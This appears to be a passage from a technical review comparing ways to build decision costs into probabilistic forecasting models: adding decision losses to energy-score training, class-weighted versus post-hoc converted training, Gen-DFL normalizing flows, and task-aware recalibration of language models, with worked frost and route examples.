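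In the synthetic task, outcomes cluster around 0 and 2.5, and the probability of the upper cluster varies with the input and averages 40%. Outcomes above 1 are dangerous, so the best level of protection depends mainly on that probability. A diffusion model trained on the energy score with 1,600 examples gave the dangerous cluster too little probability, and the resulting protection levels did not follow many of the changes in the true optimum. As w increased, the average probability of the upper cluster moved towards 40% and the protection levels followed the optimum more closely. At high w, the model overshot for some inputs. Some errors remained where the best action was no protection, which is consistent with the zero slope at the limit.

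The energy score on test data also improved slightly, so the network could represent a forecast with a better energy score than the one that training on the energy score had produced. One run of ordinary training never found the upper cluster.

Training on the decision loss alone (w = 1) kept the protection levels accurate, but the forecasts degenerated to extreme values. Many distributions lead to the same action, and without the energy score, the loss does not favor realistic ones. Such a model would be useless to anyone with a different cost function.

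Raeth and Ludwig then repeated the synthetic experiment with between 400 and 12,800 training examples. The reduction in cost shrank as the data grew and disappeared at 12,800, although the actions remained slightly more accurate. The network was the same size throughout, so scarce data caused most of the costly error in this task. This seems to contradict the theorems in which scarce data favours maximum likelihood over training on the cost, but those theorems concern large samples and models with few parameters. This network was also trained on the energy score, which may use data less efficiently than maximum likelihood. Donti and colleagues' nonlinear model had also benefited from training on the cost when it had too little data. Raeth and Ludwig used a single synthetic dataset with three training runs per size, so the exact amount of data at which the reduction disappears is uncertain.

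The two tasks with real weather data gave weaker results:

| | Wind farm, 6 hours ahead | Frost in Berlin, 24 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of costly cases | Winds above the shutdown speed, about 5% | Temperatures below freezing, about 25% |
| Model | Diffusion model, w = 0.9, λ = 5 | Implicit generative model, w = 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Main improvement | In very strong winds: energy score 12%, incurred cost 11%, per-case cost gap 22% | Over all cases: per-case cost gap about 15% |
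| Average incurred cost | About the same | About the same |
| What got worse | Forecasts at maximum production | Energy score |

The wind result fits the predicted mechanism well. The improvement appears where the decision loss is steep and data are rare, and it grows with the penalty for a shortfall. At maximum production the slope is almost zero, so the model trains there on an energy score with only a tenth of its usual weight, and its forecasts get worse. In moderate winds the forecasts become slightly more cautious, with no clear effect on the scores.

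For the operator, however, the gains and losses roughly cancelled. The gains in very strong winds could also come partly from forecasting such winds too often. That probably doesn't explain all of the gains at λ = 5, because the energy score over all cases improved too. But an implicit generative model trained with λ = 10 did overestimate the wind speed near the shutdown point.

With that second model, the benefit of adding the cost also depended on how good the forecasts already were. Trained on the energy score alone, the model already forecast very strong winds well, and adding the cost brought a consistent improvement there only at λ = 10. Raeth and Ludwig then deliberately made the forecasts worse by using a common estimate of the energy score that divides the spread term by M² instead of M(M − 1). With ten samples, this understates the reward for spread by 10%, so the forecasts become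 too narrow, especially in the tails. Adding the cost now helped at every penalty, and at high w the decisions were nearly as good as with the correct estimate. The experiment supports the diagnosis, because the benefit grew with the error in the costly region. It also suggests trying the correct estimate first, since that improved the forecasts at every wind speed and needs no cost function.

In the frost task, where the costly cases are common, there was little room to improve the decisions. The 15% is a reduction in the per-case cost gap, a measure that can reward overconfidence, and at w above 0.5 some forecasts lost almost all their spread around the freezing point. Raeth and Ludwig also report that the added cost corrected a tendency to forecast too warm on freezing days. This correction is not necessarily an improvement, since even a perfect forecast looks too warm on days selected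 because they turned out cold. The energy score also got worse. The diffusion model forecast too cold on freezing days, and the decision loss did not correct this. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that its samples may have been too far below freezing for the slope to have any effect.

These experiments are small. The networks had five hidden layers of 50 units, with three training runs per setting, and the wind test contained only 105 cases of very strong wind, all from 2021. The method also requires developers to solve an optimisation problem at every training step, choose w by comparing the energy score and the incurred cost on validation data, and train a separate model for each decision maker.

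### Training without the cost and adjusting afterwards

The most common way to put costs into training is a simpler one, in which developers multiply the loss for each case by a weight that depends on its true class. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this with deep neural networks on chest X-rays and with transformers on the CIFAR collections of small photographs. They treated a missed case of one class, such as pneumonia, as 99 times as costly as other errors.

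They compared two procedures. In the first, the network trained on log loss with a weight of 99 for the important class and 1 for the others, apart from a common scale factor. In the second, it trained on ordinary log loss, and they then converted each probability q of the important class. With two classes, the conversion is

99q / (99q + 1 − q),

which is the output with the lowest expected weighted loss when the true probability is q. They judged both procedures by the weighted loss on test data, the quantity that the first procedure had trained on:

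| Class with the extra weight | Weighted training | Ordinary training, then conversion | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% |
| Infiltration (a dense area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% |
| Cats, among 10 kinds of image | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees, among 100 kinds | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

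Each figure is the average of five runs, measured at the point in training with the lowest test loss. Except for infiltration, the worst run of the second procedure beat the best run of the first. The two procedures differed less in their decisions than in their probabilities. A measure of correct classification with the same weights rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia but did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

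Costs still mattered in the second procedure. Without the conversion, the ordinary networks did clearly worse than the weighted ones on the weighted measures.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating what a network learns from how it expresses that as probabilities. The weights lead the network to output suitably inflated probabilities, but they also reduce how much learning lowers the loss. Suppose one patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia and another has an 80% chance. The best outputs under the weighted loss are 96% and 99.7%, so learning to distinguish these patients hardly lowers the network's loss.

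The threshold weights of proper scores make this precise. Converting the outputs back to probabilities turns the class-weighted log loss into a proper score, which gives a threshold t the weight

w₁w₂ / (t(1 − t)(w₁t + w₂(1 − t))),

where w₁ and w₂ are the class weights. Equal class weights give ordinary log loss. If the class weights have the same sum in both cases, a ratio of 99 to 1 leaves the emphasis on a threshold of 1% unchanged and reduces the emphasis on a threshold of 50% to about a twenty-fifth. Someone with these costs should treat a patient as having pneumonia when the probability exceeds 1%, so the weighting seems to put the emphasis exactly where it belongs. Yet the networks did worse. One possible reason is that a network learns to recognise pneumonia partly from distinctions that don't affect this decision, and then applies what it has learned to the cases that do.

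Another possible reason is that the weights make the network learn from fewer examples. In the ten-class photographs, one image in ten shows a cat, and with a weight of 99 those images account for 92% of the total weight. Random peculiarities of the cat images then strongly influence the result. Autor and colleagues argue against an explanation based on statistical efficiency, because ordinary training should then win even without the conversion. That objection is not decisive, because the unconverted outputs estimate a different quantity, and a network could learn more and still score worse until someone converts them. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) cites a related result by Hu and colleagues, in which plain squared error learns faster than methods that use the cost if the model family contains the truth.

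The findings of Autor and colleagues and of Raeth and Ludwig conflict less than they first seem to. Neither study found an overall gain from putting the cost into training, and in both, the baseline is trained without the cost and takes it into account afterwards. On real data, adding the decision loss left the average incurred cost about the same, while class weights made the weighted loss worse. Raeth and Ludwig's clearest gain came on a synthetic task with little data.

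The class weights probably did more harm because they replaced the ordinary loss. Raeth and Ludwig's loss still has the true distribution as its target, and it keeps the energy score, a term that rewards the model for learning about the whole distribution. The class-weighted loss has no such term, and its target is an inflated probability.

### Generative models trained for the worst outcomes

In *Gen-DFL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains from a similar combination of losses. Their model is a normalizing flow, a network that turns random noise into samples and can compute the density of any outcome. Its training loss adds a multiple β of the regret to the log loss. They measure regret by the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%, so the method can also serve decision makers who want protection against bad results.

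On a simulated portfolio problem, a network that predicted single values and ignored the cost had a regret of 16.9% of the optimal cost. The regret was 6.9% for the best rival method trained on the cost, which also predicted single values, and 3.7% for *Gen-DFL*. On the hardest version of a shortest-path problem, *Gen-DFL* had a regret of 13.4%, compared with 45.8% for the network that ignored the cost.

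These comparisons change two things at once, because *Gen-DFL* both trains on the cost and forecasts a whole distribution. A separate test on the portfolio problem isolates the effect of the cost. With β = 0, the same model trained on log loss alone and had the highest regret at every level of risk. Raising β lowered the regret, so training on the cost helped in these simulations, which used very noisy data.

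The results on real data are less clear. Regret fell from 1.9% to 1.1% in an energy-scheduling task, but in a task allocating hospital beds during the COVID-19 pandemic, the differences between *Gen-DFL* and most other methods were well within the variation between runs. The true distribution is unknown in such tasks, so Wang and colleagues computed regret with a second model fitted to the data. The training loss also uses such a model, so the comparison may favour their method.

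### Recalibrating for the task after training

Developers can also leave training unchanged and correct the finished model for a particular decision. *Decision-Driven Calibration for Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty Quantification* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the constant in temperature scaling to minimise the decision maker's cost instead of log loss. This lowered costs in a simulated search-and-rescue mission.

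A single constant can make a forecast more or less confident, but it can't correct a preference for particular answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Calibration*, use a more flexible correction for language models. They ask the model the same question 20 times and sort the answers into a few categories that matter for the task, such as the ratings 0 to 4. The shares of these categories form a forecast q. With labelled examples, they then fit the recalibrated forecast

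softmax(W log q + b),

where W is a table of numbers, b is a list of numbers, and softmax turns the result into probabilities that add up to 1. Finally, they choose the answer with the lowest expected loss under this forecast. The fit uses log loss, so the cost enters only at the last step, as in the procedure that worked better for Autor and colleagues.

Perfect recalibration would give the best decisions that q alone allows, and the practical version improved decisions on most tasks. With Qwen 3 30B, choosing the best answer under the original q gave an average error of 1.18 points when rating the similarity of two sentences. Recalibration reduced this error to 0.67 and raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 78% to 88%. Temperature scaling fitted in the usual way left the similarity error at 1.18, while the decision-calibration algorithm of Zhao and colleagues reduced it to 0.70.

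Recalibration cannot add information that the forecast lacks. When one model rated the correctness of texts from 0 to 4, the recalibrated version never gave a 4, because nothing in the original forecasts distinguished the texts that deserved a 4. On a set of difficult factual questions, three of the four models improved only from a negative score to zero, probably because they learned to decline almost every question.

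Tomov and colleagues also measure each task's calibration regret, defined as the loss that perfect recalibration would save. Across models and tasks, calibration regret closely tracked the gains from recalibration, while the ECE did not. Part of that link follows from the definition. But developers can still use calibration regret to judge in advance whether recalibration is worth the effort, because it is in the units of the task.

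### Choosing a remedy by its cause

Recalibration is easier, but some errors can be fixed only by changing how the model is trained. Suppose frost costs an unprotected grower 200 and protection costs 1, so protection is worthwhile when the probability of frost is above 0.5%. Three kinds of night are equally common, with frost probabilities of 0.1%, 0.8% and 50%. A very simple model can sort the nights by coldness into only two groups.

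| Division of the nights | Forecasts | Average excess log loss | Grower's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two milder kinds together | 0.45% and 50% | 0.001 | 0.93 |
| The two colder kinds together | 0.1% and 25.4% | 0.131 | 0.73 |

Training on log loss selects the first division by a wide margin, and the grower then leaves the trees uncovered on the 0.8% nights. Both forecasts in this division are perfectly calibrated, so recalibration changes nothing. If the decision loss is measured in units of the protection cost and added to the log loss without rescaling, training selects the second division once w exceeds about 0.4. A model large enough to form three groups would solve the problem without any information about the cost.

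| Remedy | Errors it can reduce | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration on held-out data | Overconfidence and other errors that follow a pattern in the forecasts | Failure to distinguish cases that need different actions |
| A decision loss added to a proper score | Costly errors from a small or wrong model family, and sometimes from scarce data | Events that the forecast misses entirely, and errors that matter only to other users |
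| An unbiased estimate of the energy score | Forecasts that are too narrow because training used few samples | Errors from the data or the model family |
| More data near the decision threshold | Errors from too few relevant examples | Errors from a wrong model family |

The last remedy uses the cost before training starts, to decide which data to collect. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the example of a driver choosing between two routes, one that always costs 1 and one whose cost depends on conditions x between 0 and 8. The driver should switch routes at about x = 1, but the straight line that best fits the data puts the switch at x = 4. A line that fits worse overall can put it in the right place. Liu recommends collecting new data mainly between 0 and 2, because beyond x = 4 the better route is already obvious and more data would only improve the cost prediction.
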